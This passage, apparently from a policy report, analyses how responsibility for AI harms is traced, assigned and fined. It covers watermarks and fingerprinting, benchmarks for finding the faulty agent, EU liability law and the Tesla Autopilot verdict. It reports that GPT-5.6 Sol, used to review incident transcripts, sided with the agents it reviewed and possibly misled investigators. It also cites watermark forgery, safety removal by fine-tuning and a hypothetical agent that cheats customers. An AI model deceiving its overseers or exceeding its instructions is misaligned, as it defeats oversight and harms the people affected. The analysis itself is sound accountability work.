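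Some of the records were unreliable. There were also more than a thousand very long transcripts, too many for three investigators to read in six days, so they delegated most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the incident. METR reported that the model made errors that went unnoticed for some time and often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reviewing. The investigators could not rule out that it had misled them on purpose. A model from another company would have been safer, if the terms allowed one.

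Critics objected mainly to OpenAI's control over the inquiry. Common Dreams quoted two experts, Arnold and Llerena, who said that as far as they knew, everyone who had examined the incident did so with OpenAI's consent. They called for a federal body that could work with groups such as METR and compel documents and testimony. Other critics refused to call the report independent because OpenAI could redact it and could decline to invite the same people back.

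METR acknowledged part of this, writing that it knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this concern had influenced its judgment while it drafted and negotiated the text. It stood by its conclusions. By refusing a fee, METR had removed the conflict of interest that the Gujarat experiment addressed, but it still depended on OpenAI for the chance to investigate again, which it valued more than money. Only a legal right of access would remove that dependence.

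The inquiry established a good deal without access to the main model, because OpenAI handed over detailed records and let its staff answer questions. This suggests that records and answers from staff can matter more than model weights for working out what happened in a past incident. Explaining why it happened would probably have required access to the model and its training data.

Under the 2026 regulation, the Commission could set the questions and the dates itself and demand that kind of access. It is less clear whether the Commission could do so for the main model in this incident. OpenAI described the model as a research model that it never intended to release, and the AI Act largely exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market.

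## Tracing harm to a system and to those who answer for it

Even a thorough audit may not settle whom to penalise. When the authority sends its findings on the loan system to the three companies, the lender may say that it only used what it bought, the vendor may say that the underlying model changed without notice, and the developer may say that it never meant its model for lending. The authority therefore has to attribute the harm, which means establishing which system acted, whether its action caused the harm, and which company or person the law holds responsible.

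Evidence on one of these points may not settle the others. The lender's log may prove that the vendor's system refused an applicant in March 2029, but she may have had a debt that would have made any lender refuse her. Even if the fault caused the refusal, the log doesn't show whether the fault came from the vendor's training or the lender's settings. After a cyberattack, by contrast, everyone may agree that an AI agent stole a hospital's files and that whoever directed it is guilty, without knowing which model the agent used or who that person was.

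### Identifying the system that acted

The loan system is easy to identify because the lender has a contract for it and a log of its decisions. An agent that turns up on somebody else's server is much harder to identify, because the victim sees only network addresses, commands and perhaps some text.

Account records are usually the best lead. A company that hosts a model knows which account sent each request, and a victim who saved the agent's messages can ask the company to search its logs for them. The search fails if the company has already deleted those logs, and it leads to the wrong person if the account was stolen. If the account belongs to a reseller, a business that buys access to a model and sells it on, the company's records identify only the reseller, and an illicit reseller has a strong incentive not to keep records of its customers.

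A reseller's customers may not know which model they are using. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models and found that the answers from 11 of them differed statistically from those of the models Meta had released.

Such tests are one form of model fingerprinting, which identifies a model by its typical behaviour or its internal numbers. Dehghantanha and Homayoun mention related methods that check whether one model derives from another. Behavioural tests require questioning the suspect system, which is impossible once an attacker has switched it off. They also produce false matches. If a test wrongly matches 1% of models, comparing the suspect with 200 candidates would produce two false matches on average.

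A watermark can help when only text survives. In the scheme that Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023) proposed in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, software uses a secret rule to sort the possible next pieces of text into a green list and a red list, and nudges the model towards green. Somebody who knows the rule can then count the green pieces. If half the options are green each time, ordinary text of *T* pieces should contain about *T*/2 green ones, with a standard deviation of √*T*/2. For *G* green pieces, the test computes

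*z* = (*G* − *T*/2) / (√*T*/2).

A text of 200 pieces with 130 green ones gives *z* = 30 / 7.07 ≈ 4.2, which chance would produce about once in 90,000 texts. But a text of only ten pieces would be all green by chance once in 1,024 times, so a watermark is weak evidence in a short message and no evidence in a one-word loan refusal. Watermarks can also mislead investigators, because a forger could make an attack look like the work of another company's model. In *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models* (2024), Jovanović, Staab and Vechev spent less than $50 to learn a company's scheme well enough to remove or forge the mark, with an average success rate above 80%.

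None of these methods works well against open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computer. The developer has no record of the requests, the user can switch off a watermark that the generating software adds, and further training may make a fingerprint harder to detect. Even a perfect match would identify only a file that thousands of people have downloaded. Investigators then have to rely on ordinary detective work, such as finding out who paid for the server.

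Attackers are already taking advantage of this. On 24 November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that use AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. The attackers paired automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access, the two cases where a developer's account records help least. The agency added that good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen, so better security probably does more against attacks of this kind than better tracing.

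Agents could also carry identifiers, somewhat like number plates. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al., 2024) proposes giving each running instance of a system an identifier linked to information about the system and its history. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) argues that agents need new technical and legal infrastructure to make them visible. Identifiers would help most with careless users and ordinary businesses, since a criminal can remove an identifier or copy someone else's. But if most legitimate agents carried identifiers, a bank could refuse to deal with any agent that didn't.

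### Whether the system caused the harm

Courts usually begin with the but-for test, under which a fault caused a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. When a lender has refused a borrower, the court asks whether the lender would have approved the loan if the system had worked properly.

An auditor can often answer this by rerunning the application without the employment gap. But suppose nobody kept the old version of the system, and the authority has only statistics. In one region, the system refused 90 of 1,000 creditworthy applicants. Before the lender bought the system, loan officers refused 60 applicants in a similar group, so the authority estimates that the system added 30 refusals.

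Each of the 90 then has a one-in-three chance of being a victim:

(90 − 60) / 90 = 1/3.

In many civil courts, a claimant must show that their version of events is more likely than not to be true. All 90 claims fail this test, although the system harmed 30 people. A claim would succeed only if the system had more than doubled the number of refusals. Some American courts apply the same arithmetic to illnesses that people blame on drugs or chemicals.

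The calculation assumes that the system helped nobody. Suppose it approved 20 of the 60 people whom loan officers would have refused. Since it still refused 90 people in total, 50 of them must be people the officers would have approved. Each refused applicant now has a 50/90, or 56%, chance of being a victim, so all 90 claims succeed. One-third is the lowest chance that fits the figures, and the true chance could be anything up to one. Tian and Pearl (2000) work out such limits in *Probabilities of Causation*. A court that treats one-third as the exact answer is therefore using the figure most favourable to the lender.

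The lender's log may resolve the problem without the old system. Suppose it reveals who had an employment gap:

| | With a gap | Without a gap | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creditworthy applicants | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |
| Refused by the system | 36 | 54 | 90 |
| Expected refusals without the system | 6 | 54 | 60 |
| Chance that the system caused a refusal | 83% | 0% | 33% |

The 36 refused applicants with gaps can now prove their claims, and the other 54 cannot. The companies would pay €72,000, close to the €60,000 of harm. Six of the 36 would receive money they were not owed, but if all 90 claims failed, the 30 people who were owed money would get nothing. Good records therefore affect who can win a case as well as whether an authority can detect a breach.

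### Paying for a chance of harm

If the log is gone, a court could apply proportional liability, under which a defendant pays for the harm multiplied by the probability of having caused it. Each of the 90 applicants would receive a third of their €2,000 loss, or about €667, for a total of €60,000, which equals the harm done. A vendor that could have prevented the refusals for €50,000 would have had a reason to do so, whereas under the more-likely-than-not test it would have expected to pay nothing.

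The usual test can also make companies pay too much. If the system had refused 130 people instead of 90, the chance would be 70/130, or 54%, and every claim would succeed, so the companies would owe €260,000 for €140,000 of harm. In *Uncertainty over Causation and the Determination of Civil Liability* (1985), Shavell found that payment in proportion to probability gives companies better incentives than a fixed threshold.

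Proportional liability looks worse from the victims' side. Thirty people who lost €2,000 each get back only a third, or €667, and 60 people the system didn't harm get the same amount. Few people would sue for €667, so the method needs a group claim. The estimate of 60 may also be wrong. If it comes from a comparison group of 1,000 people, the true number of victims could be from about 7 to 53 through chance alone.

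Lawmakers have been reluctant to accept partial payment when the harm is severe. In *Barker v Corus* (2006), the UK's highest court held that employers who had exposed workers to asbestos were liable only in proportion to their share of the risk. Within months, Parliament restored full liability for mesothelioma, the cancer at issue. One concern was that victims would lose part of their compensation whenever a former employer had gone out of business.

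A related remedy applies when it is unclear whose product caused the harm. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), California's Supreme Court let a woman sue manufacturers of DES, a drug her mother had taken during pregnancy, without proving which of them had made the pills. Each would pay according to its share of the market. This rule would be hard to apply to AI. The drug companies had all sold the same formula, but two loan systems may treat the same applicant differently, so a vendor's market share is a poor measure of its share of the harm.

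If the vendor skipped the testing that the AI Act requires, the authority can fine the vendor without deciding which 30 of the 90 applicants were harmed as a result. The authority can still use the estimate of 30 as evidence of how serious the breach was.

However, the refused borrowers get nothing from the fine. If the vendor tested properly and the system still caused 30 wrongful refusals, there may be no breach to punish. A company can also be fined for an omission that harmed nobody, which is reasonable if the omission was dangerous but less so if it was clerical. For the loan system, the best approach seems to be a fine together with claims by the applicants whose files show an employment gap. Proportional payment is a sensible fallback if the records are gone, particularly if the lender lost them.

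### Finding the faulty step among several agents

But-for tests become harder to apply when several AI agents work together. One may search the web, another calculate and a third write the answer, and each may come from a different company. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduces Who&When, a benchmark that tests whether language models can find the source of a failure. It contains 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. For each run, three experts marked the agent responsible and the "decisive error", the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success.

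This is a but-for test, although the experts judged what a correction would have done and did not rerun the systems. The three experts spent about 84 hours in total on the labeling and felt unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels.

The researchers then gave the logs to language models. The models identified the agent most accurately when they received the whole log at once, and were right in 53.5% of cases. They identified the step most accurately when they went through the log one step at a time, but were right in 14.2% of cases, when random guessing would have been right in about 12%.

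Later methods do much better. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) first has a model map which steps used information from earlier ones, then traces how errors spread along those links. In one of its examples, a web-browsing agent correctly retrieves a table of film rankings, but a second agent overlooks a film in it, so the final answer is five instead of six. If a different company had supplied each agent, only the second company's agent would be at fault, although both contributed to the answer.

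| Test | Failed runs | Method | Right agent | Exact step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When | 184 | Zhang and colleagues, best score on each measure | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Who&When | 184 | Deng and colleagues | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| LongRCA, averaging 156 steps | 1,140 | Luo and colleagues | 52.3% | 23.6% |
| TraceElephant, natural failures | 218 | Duan and colleagues | Not tested | 27.1% |
| Who&When Pro, errors planted by researchers | 6,257 | Duan and colleagues | Not listed | 90.9% |

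*CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) reports the results on longer runs, and *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports those on planted and natural errors. Newer models explain only part of the progress. When Deng's group just gave a 2026 model the whole log, the model found the right agent 62.5% of the time but the exact step only 17.9%.

Long runs remain difficult. In *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026) found that even within Who&When, they could locate the step with the decisive error in 50.0% of the short runs from automatically designed systems but in 32.8% of the usually longer runs from a hand-built system. One reason, according to Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) in *ReCast*, is that a decisive error may look plausible when an agent makes it, because its consequences appear only several steps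 later.

The 90.9% in the table's last row is probably too high. To build Who&When Pro, researchers planted an error by adding an instruction to an agent's prompt at one step. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, showed that this can leave traces. In two of the benchmark's systems, a simple word-based classifier that processed each step's reasoning in isolation found the planted error in 95% to 100% of runs. Because it couldn't compare steps, it must have relied on something in the wording.

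In one of those systems, the agent's written reasoning also stopped after the planted error. Xu and Gao trained language models on these runs. When they then added harmless reasoning to the later steps, accuracy fell by 31 to 99 percentage points, depending on the model. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) left single-agent runs out of its test because attribution on them was "nearly saturated", but both of the systems that Xu and Gao found easy to exploit are single-agent. High scores on such runs are therefore weak evidence that a method could trace a real accident.

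Experts may also disagree because there is no single right answer. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) collected several expert opinions on each run and observed that annotators can reasonably blame different steps if they assume different correct ways to do the task. One might blame the agent that gave a vague instruction, while another might blame the agent that didn't ask for clarification.

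For now, these tools can help an investigator decide where to start reading. An investigator who treated the output of a method with 72.3% accuracy as proof would blame the wrong agent in more than a quarter of cases. The tools may be more useful for finding patterns across many cases. On the runs from the hand-built system, all three of Zhang's original methods identified the agent that caused the most failures, despite making many mistakes on single runs. An authority could use such a pattern to decide which vendor to inspect, but a court would need more evidence to decide one person's claim.

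### Dividing control among developer, vendor and lender

Knowing which component failed doesn't settle who answers for it. In Dehghantanha and Homayoun's example, a financial firm's AI assistant promotes a fraudulent product. Somebody may have poisoned the data used for fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model to a task. An entry in the firm's document store may be corrupt, an outsider may have slipped in instructions, the provider may have updated the model, or the checks on transactions may be too weak. The clients see the same bad advice in every case, but which company could have prevented it depends on the cause.

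Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding Accountability in Algorithmic Supply Chains*, argue that such outcomes result from several companies working together, so looking for a single maker is a mistake. They describe an "accountability horizon", the point in the chain beyond which a company can't see what others are doing. The lender can see the vendor but may know nothing about the developer's training data, and the developer may not know that anyone uses its model for loans. Sidhu and colleagues similarly argue that warning signs may be spread over several companies, so that none sees enough to recognise a problem.

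Cobbe's group also discusses AI sold as a service. The vendor sends requests to a model on the developer's servers, so the developer can change the model while the vendor's product is in use. The vendor still has some control because it chooses the fine-tuning data and writes the system's standing instructions, which alone can cause a fault. Ezell and colleagues recount that in May 2025, a change to the instructions of xAI's chatbot Grok led it to bring up alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations.

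A contract can shift the cost of a fault more easily than the legal duty to prevent it. If a vendor promises to cover a lender's losses, the lender can ask the vendor to reimburse what it pays a borrower, but it can't tell the borrower or the authority to go to the vendor instead. Small vendors may also have to accept whatever terms a large developer offers, so the company that bears the cost under the contract may not be the one that could have prevented the harm.

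Tests can show what each company's choices contributed. Suppose the loan fault arose from the vendor's fine-tuning and the lender's stricter cut-off, and a working copy of the system still exists. An auditor can run the 1,000 applications under each combination of the two choices.

| Vendor's fine-tuning | Lender's strict cut-off | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 60 |
| Yes | No | 70 |
| No | Yes | 65 |
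| Yes | Yes | 90 |

There would have been 25 fewer refusals without the fine-tuning and 20 fewer without the strict cut-off. That adds up to 45, although the two choices together caused only 30 extra refusals. A but-for test counts 15 applicants twice because they were refused only when both choices were in place.

One way to divide the 30 refusals between the two choices is to add the choices in each possible order and average how many refusals each one adds. Fine-tuning adds 10 if it comes first and 25 if it comes second, an average of 17.5. The cut-off adds 5 if it comes first and 20 if it comes second, an average of 12.5. Economists call this average a Shapley value, and the shares always add up to the total. No court has to divide responsibility this way, and the result ignores blame. If the vendor had warned the lender never to use the strict cut-off, most people would hold the lender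 responsible for more than 12.5 refusals.

Sometimes even the developer can't tell what caused a harm. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. Ezell's group reports that the cause wasn't obvious to OpenAI, which suspected a combination of changes that had each seemed beneficial separately. OpenAI had made all of those changes, so it answered for the result whichever ones caused it. If three companies had made them, the same uncertainty could have left users with nobody to sue.

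An agent that exceeds its instructions raises a similar difficulty. Kolt imagines a user who gives an AI agent $100,000 and tells it to make $1 million on a retail website within a few months. If the agent cheats customers, it is unclear whether the user authorised that. Kolt looks for guidance in agency law, which governs people who act on another's behalf and under their control. But he warns that the usual remedies may not work on software that makes uninterpretable decisions at great speed and scale. The threat of a penalty can deter only the people and companies behind the agent, so the law has to choose which of them to penalise.

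### When a user becomes a provider

The AI Act assigns most duties for a high-risk system to its provider, but another company can take over that role. Under Article 25, a deployer becomes the provider of a high-risk system in any of these situations:

- It puts its own name or trademark on the system.
- It substantially modifies the system, and the system remains high-risk.
- It changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that it becomes high-risk.

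In the loan example, the lender could become responsible for the testing and documentation that the vendor used to provide, even without writing any code. This would happen if it cancelled the vendor's contract and had staff ask a general chatbot which applicants to refuse, because it would then be using the chatbot for credit scoring, a high-risk purpose. Adjusting a cut-off within limits that the vendor planned for would probably not count as a substantial modification, because the Act reserves that term for changes that the original assessment did not foresee.

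The original provider must still cooperate with the new one and supply the necessary information and technical access, unless it clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. That exception gives every chatbot company a reason to put this prohibition in its terms. The exception seems fair when the company also tries to stop such uses, but much less so when it advertises to banks.

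A separate test determines when fine-tuning makes a company the provider of a general-purpose model. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines suggest checking whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the developer trained its model with 10²⁶ calculations and the vendor fine-tuned it with 10²¹, the vendor used 0.001% of that amount, so the developer remains the provider.

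The computing power used to modify a model is easy to measure but a poor guide to how much the model has changed. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) removed much of GPT-3.5 Turbo's protection against harmful requests by fine-tuning OpenAI's model on ten examples, for less than $0.20. This weakness in the measure matters little in the loan case, because the vendor still answers as the provider of the loan system. It matters more if someone alters an open model and releases it without a specific intended use, because the original developer may remain the model's only provider even though someone else caused its worst behaviour.

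Data protection law can assign responsibility differently. In its *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that a German credit agency was itself making an automated decision when it calculated a score that lenders relied on heavily. By the same reasoning, a vendor that hosted the loan system and sent scores to the lender might not escape responsibility just because the lender signed the refusal letters.

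### What EU product liability law presumes

Fines and damages follow different rules about who is liable. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026, and it treats software, including AI systems, as a product. The manufacturer of a defective product must compensate the people the product injures, even if the manufacturer was not careless. A company that supplied a defective component can also be liable, so a model's developer may have to pay alongside the manufacturer of the product that uses the model. If both are liable, the injured person can claim the full amount from either, and the two companies then settle their shares between themselves.

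The injured person must normally prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. For a complex AI system, the manufacturer holds most of the evidence. A court can therefore order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence once a claimant has presented enough facts to make the claim plausible. Disclosure is limited to what is necessary and proportionate, and trade secrets are protected. The directive also requires courts to presume certain facts.

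| Situation | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence | The product was defective |
| The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | The product was defective |
| The product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary or foreseeable use | The product was defective |
| The product was defective, and the harm is typical of that defect | The defect caused the harm |
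| Proof is excessively difficult, for example because the technology is complex, but a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

The manufacturer can rebut each presumption. Suppose an AI agent on someone's home computer deletes her family photographs, a loss the directive covers. If the manufacturer refuses to hand over the agent's log, the court presumes that the agent was defective. Because deleted files are a typical result of such a defect, the court can also presume that the defect caused the loss. The manufacturer could still win by proving that the owner deleted the photographs herself.

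An authority's findings under the AI Act may also help claimants, because a court can presume that a product is defective if it breaches a mandatory safety rule. The directive's preamble gives the example of a product that lacks the logging functions the law requires. A vendor that saves money on logging could therefore make it easier for injured people to sue.

The directive doesn't help the refused borrowers, because it covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of private data, but not discrimination alone or purely financial losses such as the cost of a more expensive loan. They must rely on national liability law, equality law or data protection law, and the rules of proof differ from country to country.

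A second law, the AI Liability Directive, might have filled part of this gap. The Commission proposed it in 2022 for claims based on a company's fault. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's fault had led to an AI system's output. A borrower who proved that the vendor had skipped its tests might not have had to prove also that the missing tests led to the refusal. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and did so later that year.

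The withdrawal left the loan applicants worse off than people physically injured by an AI system, though the proposal wouldn't have fully solved their problem. A vendor could have tried to rebut the presumption by showing that two-thirds of the refused group would have been refused anyway. The applicants would have gained most from the right to see the evidence, which could have revealed the link to employment gaps.

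### *Benavides v. Tesla*

A fatal crash in Florida shows how hard it can be to establish responsibility even when everyone knows which system was running. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S using Autopilot, its driver-assistance system. When he bent down to pick up his phone, the car ran a red light and a stop sign at about 62 mph (100 km/h). It hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. This account comes from *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site 快科技 that drew on reporting by Electrek.

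Tesla blamed the driver alone. It pointed out that he had overridden Autopilot's speed control by pressing the accelerator, and argued that no car at the time could have prevented the crash. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for, had exaggerated what the system could do, and had done too little to keep drivers attentive. On their account, the driver's inattention and Tesla's design were both but-for causes of the crash.

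Tesla and the plaintiffs also fought over the evidence. The Washington Post reported in August 2025 that the car had sent a file of video and sensor data to Tesla within about three minutes of the crash and then deleted its copy. Tesla said for years that it could not find the data. A hacker working for the plaintiffs recovered traces of the file from the car's computer, and Tesla then located the data on its servers. The plaintiffs used the data to show what the car had detected before the impact. Tesla denied hiding the data on purpose. Without the hacker, the jury might never have seen the file, and few injured people could afford such an expert.

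In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami set compensatory damages at about $129 million and assigned 33% of the fault to Tesla and the rest to McGee. Tesla's share was about $43 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million. Like a fine, punitive damages are meant to punish, but they go to the plaintiffs.

The jury found that Tesla had contributed to Benavides Leon's death and Angulo's injuries, and then assigned it 33% of the blame. For a refused applicant in the loan case, 33% would instead be the probability that the system caused the harm. Florida law made Tesla pay only its own share of the compensatory damages. Under the new EU directive, the victims could claim their full loss from the manufacturer even if a third party, such as a careless driver, also contributed.

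Tesla appealed. On 9 July 2026, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed a brief asking the federal appeals court to overturn the verdict, or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages. They argued that excessive awards discourage useful innovation and that the trial court had failed to apply Florida's legal limit. A limit based on Tesla's $43 million share of the compensatory damages would cut the $200 million punitive award to about $128 million, but one based on the full $129 million would not reduce it. The appeal was still pending when 快科技 reported on the brief later that month, seven years after the crash.

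## Deciding how large the fine should be

Suppose the authority has proved that the vendor skipped tests the AI Act required, and that its loan system wrongly refused 1,000 applicants in one year as a result. The applicants lost €2 million. A fine of the same amount would do little to deter the next vendor, because a company deciding whether to run the tests also considers its chance of never being caught.

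### Removing the gain or charging for the harm

Economists use two formulas for the fine, and both start from the same model of an offender. Becker, in *Crime and Punishment* (1974), an essay first published in 1968, assumed that people break a rule when they expect to be better off than if they obeyed it. Suppose a company gains *g* from a breach and pays a fine *F* with probability *p*. It ends up with *g* − *F* if the authority catches it and with *g* if not, so on average it gains

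*p*(*g* − *F*) + (1 − *p*)*g* = *g* − *pF*.

The breach pays as long as this is above zero. To remove the gain, the fine must be at least

*F* = *g* / *p*.

The other formula replaces the gain with the harm, *h*. The survey *Law, Public Enforcement of* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2008) sets the fine at *h* / *p*, an idea it traces to Jeremy Bentham in 1789. The expected penalty is then *p* × (*h* / *p*) = *h*, so a company breaks the rule only if it gains more than others lose.

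In earlier examples, the authority caught 18% of breaches when the logs were good. Suppose it has fewer staff and catches only 5%. The test for employment gaps costs €300,000, so the fine needed to remove the gain from skipping it is €300,000 / 0.05 = €6 million. To make the vendor bear the €2 million harm, the fine must be €2 million / 0.05 = €40 million. If the vendor had saved €2 million by skipping every test the Act requires, removing the gain would also take a €40 million fine.

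These sums cover everything the vendor pays when it is caught. If it also owes the borrowers €2 million in damages, a €38 million fine is enough. Polinsky and Shavell would add the cost of imposing the fine, since the offender causes that cost too. If the case costs the authority €500,000, the fine rises by €500,000.

Becker's model also implies that a government could save money by inspecting less and fining more, because inspectors are expensive while a fine just moves money from one party to another. A €4 billion fine with a detection probability of 0.05% gives the same expected penalty as a €40 million fine with a probability of 5%. But no vendor of this size could pay €4 billion, and fining one that much would in effect punish it for 1,999 others that weren't caught.

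Both formulas also assume that a company cares only about the average result. A fine of €40 million would take a fifth of the vendor's yearly turnover, and its owners may fear that more than the average suggests, in which case a smaller fine would be enough to deter them. However, Becker noted that people with experience of the courts tend to believe that offenders in general respond more to the chance of conviction than to the size of the punishment, which in his model would mean that offenders like taking risks. It is hard to say whether AI companies like or dislike risk. A mature lender probably dislikes it, but a start-up that expects either to dominate its market or to fail may hardly care about a fine that arrives in four years.

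### Which formula to use

The two formulas can give very different fines for the same breach, and an authority will sometimes misestimate *g* or *h*. Errors in estimating the gain matter much more than errors in estimating the harm. Polinsky and Shavell showed in *Should Liability Be Based on the Harm to the Victim* (1993) that if an authority underestimates the gain even slightly, the offender still profits, however much harm the breach does.

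Suppose the vendor's test costs €300,000, but the authority thinks it costs €250,000. The authority sets the fine at €5 million, which gives an expected penalty of €250,000. The vendor then saves €50,000 on average by skipping the test, while borrowers lose €2 million. The harm formula leaves far more room for error. An audit of 2,000 records put the number of victims between about 600 and 1,500, so the authority might estimate the harm at anything from €1.2 million to €3 million. Even the lowest estimate gives an expected penalty four times the cost of the test.

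Polinsky and Shavell compared fines based on gain with fines based on harm, using an example of one million people whose gains and harms each range from $1 to $100. With errors of up to $1 in measuring both, fines based on gain lost 32% of the benefit that perfect fines would have achieved, and fines based on harm lost less than 1%. With errors of up to $25 in measuring harm, fines based on harm still lost only 4%. The comparison is a little unfair to gain-based fines, because it sets them at exactly the estimated gain. An authority that set the fine at twice the estimated gain would avoid most of the loss.

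For some breaches, an auditor can measure only the company's gain. Nobody can say how much harm a missing log did, but the auditor can estimate what the company saved by not keeping it. The gain formula also suits conduct that a legislature wants to stop altogether. If a required test cost €3 million and prevented €2 million of harm, a vendor facing the harm formula would skip the test and accept the expected penalty. That may be economically efficient, but a legislature that has banned a practice presumably doesn't want companies to continue it whenever the penalty is lower than the cost of complying. A sensible authority might therefore calculate both sums, where it can, and start from the larger.

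The authority also has to decide whether to fine vendors for skipping the test or for the harm that followed. Suppose only one in four vendors that skip the test ends up with a faulty system. If the authority fines only vendors whose systems did harm, each fine must be €40 million. If it fines every vendor it catches without a test, the expected harm from each is a quarter of €2 million, or €500,000, so a fine of €500,000 / 0.05 = €10 million is enough. Polinsky and Shavell (2008) consider smaller fines an advantage when offenders have limited assets. Smaller fines also help when the law limits how large a fine can be.

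The less accurately audits judge guilt, the larger the fine must be to deter breaches. Suppose the authority examines one vendor in 18, proves the breach in 90% of the guilty cases it examines and wrongly penalises 10% of the innocent vendors it examines. A guilty vendor then has a 5% chance of being fined, and an innocent one has a chance of nearly 0.6%. Running the test therefore lowers a vendor's risk of a fine by only 4.4 percentage points, so removing the €300,000 gain from skipping it takes a fine of €6.75 million, instead of the €6 million that would be enough if no innocent vendors were fined.

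### What the AI Act allows

The Act caps each fine at a fixed sum or a share of the company's worldwide turnover in the previous year, whichever is higher. The table shows these caps for the three companies, based on Osborne Clarke's copy of the amended Act and leaving aside the special rules for smaller firms.

| Breach | Ceiling | Vendor (€200 million) | Lender (€1 billion) | Developer (€20 billion) |
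|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using AI in a banned way | €35 million or 7% | €35 million | €70 million | €1.4 billion |
| Breaking the duties of providers or deployers of high-risk systems | €15 million or 3% | €15 million | €30 million | €600 million |
| Giving a national authority false or incomplete information | €7.5 million or 1% | €7.5 million | €10 million | €200 million |
| Breaking the duties for general-purpose models | €15 million or 3% | Does not apply | Does not apply | €600 million |

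The vendor's limit may be much lower. For small and medium-sized enterprises, the limit is the lower of the two amounts, and the 2026 amendment extended this rule to "small mid-cap" companies, except for banned practices. Three per cent of the vendor's turnover is €6 million, so that would be its limit instead of €15 million.

Whether the vendor qualifies depends on its number of employees and its balance sheet. According to the Council of the EU, the Commission's definition covers companies with fewer than 750 employees and either a turnover of up to €150 million or a balance sheet of up to €129 million. The vendor's turnover is too high, but software companies often own little, so its balance sheet could easily be within the limit. Regulation Tomorrow's *European Parliament announces agreement on simplified rules for small mid cap companies* (2026) reports a provisional deal on wider limits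 for certain other EU laws, with fewer than 1,000 employees and a turnover of up to €200 million. If those limits ever applied to the AI Act, the vendor's turnover would also be low enough, though only narrowly.

The ceiling caps *F*, so the authority can reach a given expected penalty only by raising *p*. The detection probability it needs is the gain or the harm divided by the ceiling.

| Aim | Fine needed if *p* is 5% | *p* needed with a €15 million ceiling | *p* needed with a €6 million ceiling |
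|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the €300,000 saved on one test | €6 million | 2% | 5% |
| Remove the €2 million saved on all tests | €40 million | 13% | 33% |
| Make the vendor bear €2 million of harm | €40 million | 13% | 33% |

At a detection probability of 5%, the €15 million ceiling gives an expected penalty of €750,000. That is enough to make the vendor run the €300,000 test but not the full €2 million programme. Under the €6 million ceiling, the expected penalty only equals the cost of the €300,000 test. Deterrence is weaker still for smaller firms. A start-up with a turnover of €20 million could sell the same system to the same lender and do the same harm, but its fine could not exceed €600,000. The authority would have to catch half of such start-ups to remove a gain of €300,000.

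Neither formula includes turnover, so neither justifies a larger fine just because a company is larger. Two vendors that do the same harm with the same chance of detection should pay the same fine. The best case for linking ceilings to turnover is practical, since a company with more customers can usually do more harm and save more by cutting corners. A fixed limit high enough for the developer would therefore allow fines that ruin most vendors.

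Authorities will rarely impose the maximum. When national authorities set a fine, Article 99 requires them to consider all relevant circumstances, including, where appropriate:

- how serious the breach was, how long it lasted, how many people it affected and how much damage they suffered
- what the company gained, or what losses it avoided
- the company's size, turnover and market share
- whether it acted intentionally or negligently, and what precautions it had taken
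- how the authority learned of the breach, and whether the company reported it
- whether the company cooperated and tried to limit the harm
- whether other authorities have already fined it for the same conduct.

The list covers both *h* and *g* but leaves out *p*. An authority that multiplied the harm by 20 because it catches one vendor in 20 would have to rely on the general requirement that penalties be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive". By the formula, a fine that large is dissuasive, but the vendor's lawyers would surely argue that it isn't proportionate. Courts may well side with the vendor, since fining one company for breaches by others that escaped seems unfair. In the Tesla case, three American attorneys general wanted to limit punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages. Under such a limit, a defendant pays at most four times the harm in total, which covers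 the full expected harm only if at least a quarter of offenders are caught.

Fewer factors apply to developers of general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Article 101* (2026) page lists the nature, gravity and duration of the breach, proportionality, and any commitments the developer has made, for instance under a code of practice. A developer can be fined only if it acted intentionally or negligently.

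A national authority can also order a vendor to withdraw a system that breaks the rules. If the loan system brings in half of the vendor's €200 million turnover at a 20% profit margin, six months off the market costs €10 million in profit. With a €15 million fine, the vendor loses €25 million in total, and the detection probability needed to cover the harm falls from 13% to 8%.

### Fixed caps in American states

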